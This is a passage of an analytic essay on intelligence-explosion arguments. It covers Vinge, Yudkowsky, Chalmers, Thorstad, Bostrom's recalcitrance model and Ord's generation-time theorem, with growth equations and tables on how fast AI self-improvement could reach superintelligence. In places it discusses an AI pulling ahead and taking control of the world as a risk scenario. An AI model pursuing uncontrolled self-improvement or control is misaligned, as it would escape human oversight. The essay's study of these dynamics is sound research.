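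If the gains in intelligence ran out early, Chalmers thinks greater speed and numbers might still produce something close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. This fallback depends much more on hardware than his main argument does. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a mind that started at human speed would have to double its speed 27 times. If every doubling came from chips improving at the pace of Moore's law, this would take more than fifty years.

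The argument also leaves the timing largely open. If each generation takes a month, 49 generations take about four years, but if each takes five years, 49 generations take 245 years. Yudkowsky's account of the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, shows how much generation time can matter. Each fission caused an average of 1.0006 further fissions (k = 1.0006), and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons came from later decays instead of directly from fission. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

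The size of the percentage gain also matters. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy points out that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially without producing a "wealth explosion". At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 463 years.

### Hardware trends as evidence of dates

People who wanted to predict a date needed another basis for it, and the steady improvement of computers was the obvious choice. Vinge used it in 1993 because most of the routes he saw to superhuman intelligence depended on hardware. He thought it might come from AI, from large computer networks, or from people closely linked to computers. He treated only a fourth route, biological improvement of the brain, as independent of hardware, and in 2003 he added that this route also depended on it indirectly.

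In 1993 the hardware trend gave only a rough date, because nobody knew how much computing power a brain has. Vinge described a workshop from the year before, where most participants thought computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that they might be ten billion times too weak. If the second minority was right, Vinge wrote, there might never be a singularity. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, because people couldn't automate the increasingly complicated work of designing it.

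In 2003 Vinge decided that this had left out the best argument against a singularity, that powerful hardware might not be enough. He wrote in notes that year, printed in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), that programmers might never learn to organise such hardware into a superhuman mind. He proposed a half-serious "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. If that were true, each doubling of hardware effectiveness would add the same amount to that maximum, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what computers could do. Making hardware a million times better would help only twice as much as making it a thousand times better.

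Vinge still considered 2005 to 2030 a reasonable range, but now recommended watching large software projects and attempts to apply ideas from biology to large networks. In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) listed failing software projects and weak demand for faster hardware among the signs that no singularity was coming. At another conference that year, Vinge (2005) described the singularity as the scenario in which exponential hardware growth lasts at least long enough to create our successors. So, unlike Muehlhauser and Salamon, Vinge never dropped the trend altogether, but he needed it to last only until the first superhuman intelligence existed.

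Yudkowsky changed his mind more completely. In a 1996 essay, he predicted a singularity by 2021, partly by extrapolating hardware trends. Chalmers, who considered software the main obstacle to AI, noted in 2010 that Yudkowsky had marked the essay obsolete and no longer endorsed its date or its argument. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* explains why Yudkowsky came to reject such forecasts. It opens with an imaginary debate with Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in about 2010, because he estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and that supercomputers would reach that speed by then. They did, but human-level AI didn't arrive.

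Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph, so even a good forecast of it doesn't produce a date. This also explains why Moravec's forecast looked more reliable than it was. If computing power doubles every two years, getting the brain's speed wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by less than seven years, but a mistake about how to build a mind could move it by far more.

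Yudkowsky thinks we should ignore estimates like Moravec's entirely, which seems to go too far. We can't use them to predict the year human-level AI will arrive, but it was reasonable to think it less likely in 1960 than in 2010 because the computers of 1960 were so much weaker. More computing power makes it possible to try more methods, even if nobody knows which of them will work.

Yudkowsky makes a better case against extending the trend past human-level AI. At a talk in about 2004, he asked Kurzweil why Moore's law should stay on its old course once AI could think thousands of times faster than human engineers. Kurzweil answered that the AI's faster research would keep it on course. Yudkowsky considered this a kind of graph worship, since human thought had produced the trend and something much faster would now be doing the thinking. Kurzweil could still be right if each doubling required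 far more research than the last, because AI might then take over the research without making the doublings come any faster. But he would need evidence about how difficult the research was becoming, and the past curve alone doesn't provide it.

### Cheap computing power that is waiting for software

If hardware improves while software lags behind, there will already be plenty of computing power to run the first human-level AI when it arrives. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term "hardware overhang" for a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software does. As soon as one such system existed, there would probably be many. If the software came first, the earliest systems would be expensive and remain rare until hardware became cheaper.

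Suppose the hardware for one human-level AI costs $1 billion today, but nobody works out how to write the software for another twenty years. If price-performance doubles every two years in the meantime, the hardware will cost about $1 million, and $1 billion will buy enough to run about a thousand copies. Vinge expected a similar delay in 1993, when he wrote that developing the software would probably involve many false starts, so intelligent machines would not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

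An overhang can also exist without any delay. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) argues that if human-level AI comes from something like today's language models, the hardware that trained the first one could run millions of copies of it at once. Training such a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy. The developer would therefore own the hardware for a huge artificial workforce on the day training finished, even if chips hadn't improved for years.

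Better software can have a similar effect by reducing the computation each task requires. The LessWrong article *computing overhang* gives the example of a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. If AI could find similar improvements in its own software, the same machines could run many more copies of it, or more capable versions. For this reason, a commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* proposed that the term mean the gap between the intelligence people first get from a given amount of computing power and what AI could get from it after several rounds of improvement.

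In all these cases, the outcome depends on how much computing power exists when the software arrives, whether or not that power is still growing. Decades of Moore's law may explain why there is enough, but the chips would still exist if the law had ended the year before. Slow progress in software is therefore not necessarily reassuring. If hardware keeps getting cheaper during the delay, a later arrival means that more copies of the first human-level AI can run at once, and the change will probably be more sudden.

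## The view that acceleration is needed and is unlikely

Unlike some critics of the singularity, who deny that a machine could ever be as intelligent as a person, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI might come close to human level. He objects to the growth that advocates expect afterwards. His definition of the singularity hypothesis includes accelerating growth, so evidence that growth won't accelerate counts against the hypothesis.

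Thorstad stresses that the growth has to last until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and controls their future. Rapid growth can end early, as it did for world population, so rapid progress in AI today wouldn't be enough to support the hypothesis. Advocates have to show that AI would keep improving quickly until its intelligence had multiplied by a hundred or a thousand, the minimum that the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel have in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a model of much faster growth, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

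Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow like this:

- Sustained growth at such rates would be extraordinary, so we shouldn't expect it without extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find, as in medicine, where a billion dollars of research led to over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, so AI progress will slow down unless every important part of it can speed up.
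- Growth eventually runs into limited resources and the laws of physics, as it has with transistors.
- Exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear improvements in tasks such as chess and weather prediction.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, meaning that it seems unlikely before we consider the specific evidence for it. He argues that advocates can't meet their burden of proof by showing that very fast growth is physically possible, or by offering a few suggestive considerations.

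The lower a hypothesis's prior probability, the more evidence it needs. Suppose we find evidence that is a hundred times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Someone who started by giving the hypothesis a 0.1% chance should now give it about 9%, while someone who started at 10% should now give it about 92%. Thorstad doesn't say what the prior probability should be.

A low figure seems right for Bostrom's model, since it is hard to think of any technology that has improved a thousandfold in eighteen months. Thorstad also calls sustained exponential growth extraordinary, but transistor counts have grown exponentially for about fifty years. He could answer that transistors aren't intelligence and that each doubling required more research than the last. Those are reasonable grounds for doubt, but sustained exponential growth still has a precedent in technology.

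Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of a 2022 working paper, but "undersupported" in the abstract of the published article. The milder word fits better, because even a successful burden-of-proof argument shows only that a claim lacks support, not that it is false. Yet Thorstad also writes in the published article that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, which is a much stronger conclusion.

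### Whether Chalmers and Bostrom meet the burden

Chalmers's main support for the proportionality thesis is his comparison of Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single favourable case. Sceptics can accept that a better designer sometimes produces a much better machine, but they deny that the gains would persist through a long series of improvements. The example also comes from the beginning of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries.

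This objection is strong, because even slightly shrinking gains can stop the series far short of superintelligence, and one story about Turing isn't enough to show that the gains would hold up well enough. But Thorstad's examples don't settle the question either. He points out that agricultural research spending in rich countries rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Unlike better wheat, though, better AI might do the research that leads to further improvements.

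Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring a proportionate gain in design ability. Chalmers could avoid the problem by claiming only that better designers of AI produce AI that is better at designing AI. Thorstad replies that Turing would then be a poor example, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person. He is right about the example, but the revised thesis could still be true. Chalmers would then need a further argument that systems good at designing AI would be highly intelligent in other ways too.

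Bostrom uses Moore's law as evidence for later acceleration. In his equation, the rate at which intelligence rises equals the design effort divided by the difficulty of adding one more unit of intelligence. He supposes that AI systems double in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant human effort, as hardware and software together have done in the past. Each unit must then get easier to add as the total rises. Once AI supplies the design effort, that effort also rises with its intelligence, and the equation gives singular growth.

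Thorstad answers that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, since a doubling took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. This correction is fair, but it weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad thinks, because Bostrom's equation uses the effort per unit, not per doubling. If transistor counts doubled every two years, a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971 for eighteen times the effort, so each extra transistor took far less effort to add. Bostrom's equation would still give singular growth if intelligence rose in proportion to transistor counts. Thorstad has a better objection, which is that intelligence does not rise in that proportion.

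### Earlier arguments that research would slow down

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but thought nobody could write the software for it without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. They also thought that the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more about it, which they called the "complexity brake". For example, closer study of the brain had revealed ever more variation in its structure, which required more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Kurzweil's timetable required brain science to speed up enormously, and they expected the complexity brake to prevent that.

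Allen and Greaves didn't think a detailed brain scan would be enough to build a working copy, because that would also require knowing how the parts behave together. They didn't expect much from AI built from scratch either. Medical programs, they wrote, contained a great deal of information about the human body but couldn't work out that a tightrope walker would have good balance. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* points out that they offered no measurements of progress in brain science or AI. Without any, it is hard to know whether slow progress would lead to a singularity before or after 2045, which was then 34 years away.

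Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen and Greaves had ignored the arguments of *The Singularity Is Near*. But both sides expected the software to depend on progress in understanding the brain. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, questioned that assumption, arguing that engineers could scan and simulate a brain without understanding it.

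So far Cannon has been right that AI doesn't need a theory of the brain, although the progress came from training neural networks on huge amounts of text, not from brain scans. These models can explain why a tightrope walker needs good balance. The complexity brake may still describe neuroscience well, and 2045 is some way off, but AI has advanced much further than Allen and Greaves thought possible without a deep understanding of cognition.

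The cognitive scientists Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti made a related argument in *The Slowdown Hypothesis* (2012), a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*. They believed that human-like AI was possible, but that each success would reveal components of intelligence that researchers hadn't known about. Their mathematical model adds up how far AI falls short on every known component. Research gradually reduces each shortfall, but after some years many of the components give rise to a new one, on which AI has made no progress. In one version, the total shortfall keeps growing. In a milder version, later components matter less and appear less often, but the total still stays near its original level for a century.

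The growing shortfall follows from the assumptions. If the number of components keeps rising by a fixed percentage and research on each new one starts from nothing, the total shortfall must eventually grow, however quickly researchers deal with the older ones. The total also leaves out undiscovered components, so it can rise even while AI improves at everything. Plebe and Perconti give another formula that includes undiscovered components, and in it the shortfall never rises, because discovering a component doesn't add to it. They don't use this formula for forecasting because nobody has a complete list of components.

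Plebe and Perconti admitted that they had no conclusive argument and relied on the history of the field. In 1959, for instance, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered cells in the brain's visual cortex that respond to lines at particular angles. This seemed to be a first step towards artificial vision, but these cells turned out to handle only a small, simple part of vision. In language, Plebe and Perconti's example was a small neural network that Jeffrey Elman described in 1990. It learned some grammar and meaning from a vocabulary of a few words, and they thought no model in the next twenty years had matched that achievement.

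The long pause in language research didn't mean that progress would keep slowing down. Elman trained his network to predict the next word, and developers have since used the same task, with far larger networks and far more text, to produce models that converse fluently. Plebe and Perconti also wrote that no AI system could design new algorithms, which they considered the most important ability for a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites a 2022 system that found a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices, and more recent systems that help write the code for new AI.

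In a comment on the chapter, Yudkowsky argued that a model of diminishing returns should also fit the past. Under steeply diminishing returns, evolution should have taken far longer to get from *Australopithecus*, an ape-like relative of early humans, to modern humans than from the first brains to *Australopithecus*, but it took far less time. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example applies to this evidence too, since it can't show what happens beyond human level. Yudkowsky also said that Moore's law had already broken down, but he didn't think this made an intelligence explosion any less likely.

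### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad argues that good ideas would get harder to find even for artificial researchers. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish get caught first no matter who is fishing, so the difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researcher. AI may be better than people at mastering a large body of knowledge, but it will still use up the easy discoveries.

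A better reply is that progress might accelerate even though ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of an AI's research ability requires one and a half times as much work as the previous doubling. Since the improved AI does twice as much work per month, each doubling takes only three-quarters as long as the one before. If ideas got harder to find faster, so that each doubling required three times as much work as the last, each would take one and a half times as long and progress would slow down.

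In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue similarly about the economy that lower returns to research than current estimates suggest wouldn't rule out explosive growth, partly because of what they expect computation to cost. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, calls the evidence on software research mixed but finds it plausible that the returns are high enough for hyperbolic growth.

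Thorstad knows that some models of explosive growth include diminishing returns, and he treats this as a concession to his side. He argues that even a small decline in returns becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement. That is true, but the AI's ability to do research also grows over those rounds. Which grows faster is an empirical question that examples from other fields can't settle.

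Other defenders give up the most dramatic version of the hypothesis. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on recent criticism by philosophers, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. It still treats as credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities enough to matter for safety. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, similarly thinks an intelligence explosion is credible but probably won't happen, as he says in the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

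Thorstad welcomes attempts to argue for catastrophic risk from AI without relying on a singularity, but says this is harder to do. If an AI system improves more slowly, its rivals have time to compete and people have time to react, so it is harder to see how it could take control of the world.

### Whether the sceptics have refuted superintelligence or only its speed

Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take only twenty years. Growth is exponential in both cases, because the percentage rate is constant. He offers these figures to show that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. But Chalmers allows decades, so twenty years is soon enough for him.

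Harris's *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, describes the singularity hypothesis as the claim that AI will far surpass the most intelligent human within years or months at most. For support, Harris cites Chalmers on how far AI would surpass us and Bostrom on how quickly. The combined claim is more demanding than the one Chalmers made. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers defined a singularity as a "rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", which has to be fast but doesn't have to keep getting faster.

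An argument that the growth rate won't rise therefore doesn't refute Chalmers's conclusion. Sceptics also have to show that growth would start slowly or slow down a great deal. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings, would take if the first doubling took two years.

| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| The same | 20 years |
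| 10% longer | 32 years |
| 25% longer | 67 years |
| 50% longer | 227 years |
| Twice as long | 2,046 years |

Harder research, bottlenecks and limited resources could lead to any of the outcomes in the last four rows. Thorstad doesn't estimate which is most likely. Physical limits might also stop growth short of a thousandfold increase, but we can't infer how intelligent a machine could be from the fact that transistors can't shrink much further.

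Thorstad accepts that his reasons don't make a singularity physically impossible. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh rejects runaway exponential growth but says explicitly that he isn't predicting that AI will fail to reach superhuman intelligence. These sceptics have given reasons to doubt that AI would pull far ahead of us in months, and weaker reasons to doubt that it would do so within a few decades, but they haven't shown that it would never happen.

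## How fast growth must be for each version of the conclusion

How fast growth must be depends on the conclusion. The weakest conclusion is that AI will eventually be far above human level. A stronger one is that AI will reach that level within a few years of taking over AI research. The strongest is that AI's capability will pass every finite level by a fixed date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

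Here, "far above human level" means a thousand times the starting level, or about ten doublings, and "a few years" means five. Both figures are arbitrary, and the first makes sense only on a scale where doubling an AI's capability means something. Good claimed less than this. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* points out that he was mainly concerned with how the explosion begins, and less with how far it goes or how fast its later stages are.

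### The growth equation

Many models of self-improving AI come down to one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how quickly it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent p sets how strongly the AI's capability affects its rate of improvement. If p is 0, the AI gains the same amount each month however capable it is. If p is 1, an AI that is twice as capable gains twice as much per month, and if p is 2, it gains four times as much.

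Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). As A rises, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1, and increases if p is above 1. So in this model, progress accelerates in percentage terms only when p is above 1.

To find how long a given rise takes, start at A = 1 and add up the time for each small gain, which is dA divided by kA^p. When p equals 1, the total is (log A)/k, where log is the natural logarithm. It increases by the same amount with every doubling, so growth is exponential. For any other p, the total is:

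t = (1 − A^(1−p)) / (k(p − 1))

If p is above 1, A^(1−p) shrinks towards zero as A grows, so the total time never exceeds 1/(k(p − 1)), and A becomes infinite after that time. With p = 2 and k = 0.2 per year, for example, this takes five years. If p is below 1, the total time increases without limit as A grows, so A is finite at every date. Growth is linear when p is 0 and between linear and exponential when p is between 0 and 1.

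The equation also implies that each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. In the reply to Thorstad about ideas getting harder to find, doublings that each take three-quarters as long as the last correspond to a p of about 1.4, and those that each take one and a half times as long correspond to a p of about 0.4.

### Getting there eventually

As long as k is positive, A eventually passes every level, whatever p is. Even if p were −1, so that each doubling took four times as long as the last, AI would reach a thousand times its starting level. If the first doubling took a month, this would take about 29,000 years. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) similarly argues that if the singularity means only that AI overtakes humans, the growth leading up to it can be linear or even slower.

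This conclusion follows too easily from the equation, though, because the equation puts no upper limit on A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes this as a by-product of raising A to a power, and more flexible equations allow growth to level off. The simplest example is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. While A is small compared with K, the second term hardly matters and growth is almost exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth slows to a stop.

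Toby Ord, who wrote that paper, lists several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge and couldn't predict every chaotic system. That limit might be very far above us, but others might be much lower. Silicon chips may never get close to the physical limits of computation. Neural networks may never make the best use of the chips, and the available data may lack what an AI needs to learn some skills. Improvement might also stall before it reaches any of these limits because of a limitation in the AI that started the process.

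We can infer very little about the ceiling on AI's intelligence from the speed of its growth. Growth could be fast but stop at twice human level, or slow but continue until it reached a million times human level. Anyone who denies that AI will ever be far more intelligent than humans therefore needs an argument about the ceiling, such as Chalmers's case where each gain is half the one before, so the total approaches a limit. An argument about speed can only show that the result would come later, although for most purposes a delay of 29,000 years would be as good as a refutation.

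### Getting there within a few years

Suppose AI has taken over AI research and the first doubling afterwards takes time D. The table shows how long ten doublings take for different values of p.

| p | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | If D is one month | If D is one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as long | 1,023D | 85 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.75 | 19% longer | 25D | 2 years | 25 years |
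| 1 | The same | 10D | 10 months | 10 years |
| 1.33 | 21% shorter | 4.4D | 4.4 months | 4.4 years |
| 2 | Half as long | 2D | 2 months | 2 years |

Growth is exponential in the third-to-last row and singular in the last two. When p is 0.75, the percentage growth rate falls from the start, but with a D of one month, growth still produces a thousandfold rise in about two years. Accelerating growth with a p of 1.33 and a D of one year takes more than twice as long to produce the same rise.

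Whether the five-year conclusion requires acceleration depends on D. If D is six months, ten equal doublings take five years. If D is longer, the doublings have to get shorter, for example by about 17% each time when D is one year. If D is only one month, each doubling could take 36% longer than the last and the tenth would still end within five years.

Both sides therefore need an estimate of D as well as p. D depends on how fast AI was improving before automation and on how much automation speeds up the research. Suppose capability had been doubling once a year and automation made research ten times as fast. D would be about five weeks, and ten equal doublings would take one year. If each doubling took 19% longer than the last, the ten doublings would take about two and a half years.

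A single jump in speed can therefore have the effects that are supposed to require sustained acceleration, even if progress was not accelerating beforehand. Ord argues that a tenfold speed-up alone would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, because safety research and society's response might not speed up with it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, gives a reason to take such a jump seriously. It predicts very rapid technological development, such as a century's worth of progress in a decade, once AI can do a meaningful share of researchers' work. The paper expects this even if computing power soon stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly than before, and the prediction doesn't depend on AI improving its own software. But the prediction is about technology in general, and a century of progress in chemistry and engineering would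 transform the world without necessarily making AI a thousand times as capable.

There have been two large jumps of this kind, if Hanson's account of economic growth is right. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, quotes Hanson's doubling times for the world economy as 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks, and ten doublings at that steady rate would take about five months. Bostrom doesn't rest his case for superintelligence on this pattern, but the two jumps show that a growth rate can rise more than a hundredfold without growth becoming singular. Each transition took far longer than five years, though.

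It is uncertain how large a jump automation could produce. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person won't necessarily do research a hundred times as fast. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that digital researchers would still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results, and that they couldn't speed up chip manufacturing as much as they liked. If waiting takes up a tenth of research time today and can't be shortened, even infinitely fast thinking would make research only ten times as fast. This is a better objection for sceptics to raise than whether growth keeps accelerating, because it applies to steady growth too.

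Bostrom's terms for the speed of the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence cover all these cases. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. With a D of one month, most of the growth in the table would count as a moderate takeoff. For ten equal doublings to fit in a single day, D would have to be less than two and a half hours.

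### When growth becomes singular

The strongest conclusion is the only one that always requires acceleration, and acceleration isn't enough for it. The growth equation hides this, because any p above 1 makes growth both super-exponential and singular. To separate the two, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* replaces kA^p with f(A), which can be any function of capability:

dA/dt = f(A)

If A grows at rate f(A), a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the integral of 1/f(A). If f(A) is always positive and this integral is finite, A becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Growth is super-exponential if the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually exceeds every fixed level. This is easier to satisfy than the blow-up condition.

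The function A log A, which Kurzweil preferred, satisfies only the easier condition, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is infinite. When dA/dt = A log A, log A grows in proportion to itself, so log A grows exponentially and A is the exponential of an exponential. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but A is still finite at every date.

Ord suggests that growth like this might come about if each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, A, because researchers benefit a little from one another's discoveries. Their combined contribution is then A log A. Ord considers this plausible but thinks that duplicated work or harder problems could easily prevent it.

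A slightly larger function is enough to make growth singular. If f(A) is A(log A)², log A grows hyperbolically, so both log A and A become infinite at a fixed date. A eventually grows faster than any hyperbola, which makes this a counterexample to the statement by Genewein and colleagues that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity.

These distinctions depend on how the function behaves all the way to infinity, so nobody could settle them by measuring AI progress for a few years. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If growth kept rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure would never become infinite, although it would pass a thousand times its starting level in the fourteenth month. Someone watching the first few months might still think a singularity was approaching.

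### Why a singularity needs ever shorter rounds

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and accounting for it makes singular growth much harder to achieve.

If every round takes a month, only twelve rounds fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A can't become infinite in that year or any other, however quickly the gains grow. Suppose A doubles in the first month, quadruples in the second, and rises eightfold and then sixteenfold in the next two. After four months, it is 1,024 times its starting level. If this pattern continues, the average time per doubling keeps falling towards zero, but there is still no singularity because each round still takes a month.

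To allow for rounds of different lengths, Ord proves a theorem with two conditions. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the gain it produces. Capability has a singularity if, and only if:

- the sum of all the generation times, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ and so on, is finite
- the sum of all the gains, ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ and so on, is infinite

The proof is short. If the times have a finite total, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and if the gains have no finite total, those rounds carry A past every level. Both conditions are necessary. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. If the gains have a finite total, A never exceeds it, even after infinitely many rounds. Ord names the condition on the times after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps.

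Generation times that halve each round, as in Solomonoff's series of chip designs, meet the condition because their sum is finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum has no limit, so they don't meet it. The gains don't need to grow. They can stay the same size or even shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because the total gain still has no limit.

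Ord compares two extreme cases to show how little the size of the gains matters. In the first, round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is slightly less, and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second case is singular, even though its gains are tiny.

In practice, though, the singular case is far slower. If A starts at 1, it reaches 2,048 in less than two years with the enormous gains. With the tiny gains, it takes about 63 years to reach 100 and about 100 years to reach 1,000, which happens less than two days before it becomes infinite. Whether growth is singular is a separate question from how fast it is, and only the speed matters to anyone worried about the next few years.

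### Why a minimum generation time rules it out

If every round takes at least some minimum time, even one second, infinitely many rounds can't fit into a finite time, so there is no singularity. Ord thinks there almost certainly is such a minimum for the improvements that matter. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades to design. Better methods for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, take months. An AI can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes it good at research, and rewriting it repeatedly without changing the model would soon stop helping.

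A larger gain in one round need not make the next round shorter, either. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, makes this point and adds that checking each new system may require more resources. A company might even choose longer rounds as its systems become more capable, to test them more thoroughly.

Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth depends on the gain per round. It is linear if each round adds a fixed amount, and exponential, which may be very fast, if each round multiplies capability by a fixed factor. With a 10% gain per round, a thousandfold rise takes 73 rounds. That is about seventeen months if a round can't be shorter than a week, and about eighteen years if it can't be shorter than three months. Either minimum would rule out a singularity, but with 10% gains only the three-month minimum would also rule out the five-year conclusion.

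Ord considers gains of a fixed percentage quite plausible, and describes how an intelligence explosion might then unfold:

- While people do the research, AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
- As AI takes over the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
- Once AI does all the work and the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
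- As capability approaches a ceiling, growth slows down and the whole curve turns out to be S-shaped.

In this sequence, progress accelerates only during the handover from people to machines, and most of the growth could come afterwards. If full automation cut the doubling time to a month, capability would increase about a thousandfold in ten months with no further acceleration. Progress may not follow this sequence. If each round of improvement brought a larger gain than the last, growth would stay super-exponential even if every round took the same time. A low ceiling on capability might also end growth before the fast exponential phase was well under way.

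Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. These reports would be useful even though a singularity is unlikely, because a fall in generation time would be one of the clearest signs that AI was speeding up AI research.

### Bostrom's eighteen months

In Bostrom's equation, the rate at which intelligence, I, rises equals design effort divided by difficulty, which he calls "recalcitrance". Part of the effort comes from people and part from the AI itself. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point where the AI starts to contribute more than everyone else combined.

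In the simpler of Bostrom's two cases, recalcitrance is constant and the AI supplies all the effort in proportion to its intelligence, which therefore grows exponentially. Bostrom thinks even this could be extremely fast, with a doubling time of seconds in some scenarios, so the argument for a fast takeoff doesn't require the growth rate to keep rising.

The other case is the singular one. To make a constant human effort c double the system's capacity every eighteen months before the crossover, Bostrom sets recalcitrance to 1/I, which gives dI/dt = cI. At the crossover, the AI contributes as much effort as the people do. If recalcitrance goes on falling in the same way, the equation becomes:

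dI/dt = (c + I)I

The two terms in the bracket are the human effort and the AI's own. When I is large, the right-hand side is close to I², so growth is almost the same as in the growth equation with a p of 2. Intelligence reaches ten times its starting level in 15.5 months and a hundred times in 17.7. It passes a thousand times that level less than a day before it becomes infinite at 18 months. (Bostrom's figure of 17.9 months for the thousandfold rise should be 17.97.)

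The last tenfold rise before a thousand therefore takes about a week, which is too short to train and test a series of new AI systems if each round takes a month. If the AI instead improves in monthly rounds, each adding a month's growth at the rate the equation gives for the start of that month, intelligence is only about twelve times its starting level after eighteen months and never becomes infinite. But it passes a thousand times that level in the twenty-third month, or after two and a half years if rounds take three months. Taking generation time into account therefore removes the singularity but delays the thousandfold rise surprisingly little. However, the last monthly round has to multiply intelligence by twelve, and the equation gives no reason to believe that a month's work could do that.

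Falling recalcitrance makes a much bigger difference. If it stayed at its crossover level, a thousandfold rise would take about thirteen and a half years, and the doubling time would settle back to eighteen months. Kurzweil told Yudkowsky to expect this, with AI's extra effort merely keeping the old trend going. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* doubted Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, arguing that cheap hardware and existing text to learn from could each give a new AI a one-time boost, but that developers had probably used up both already.

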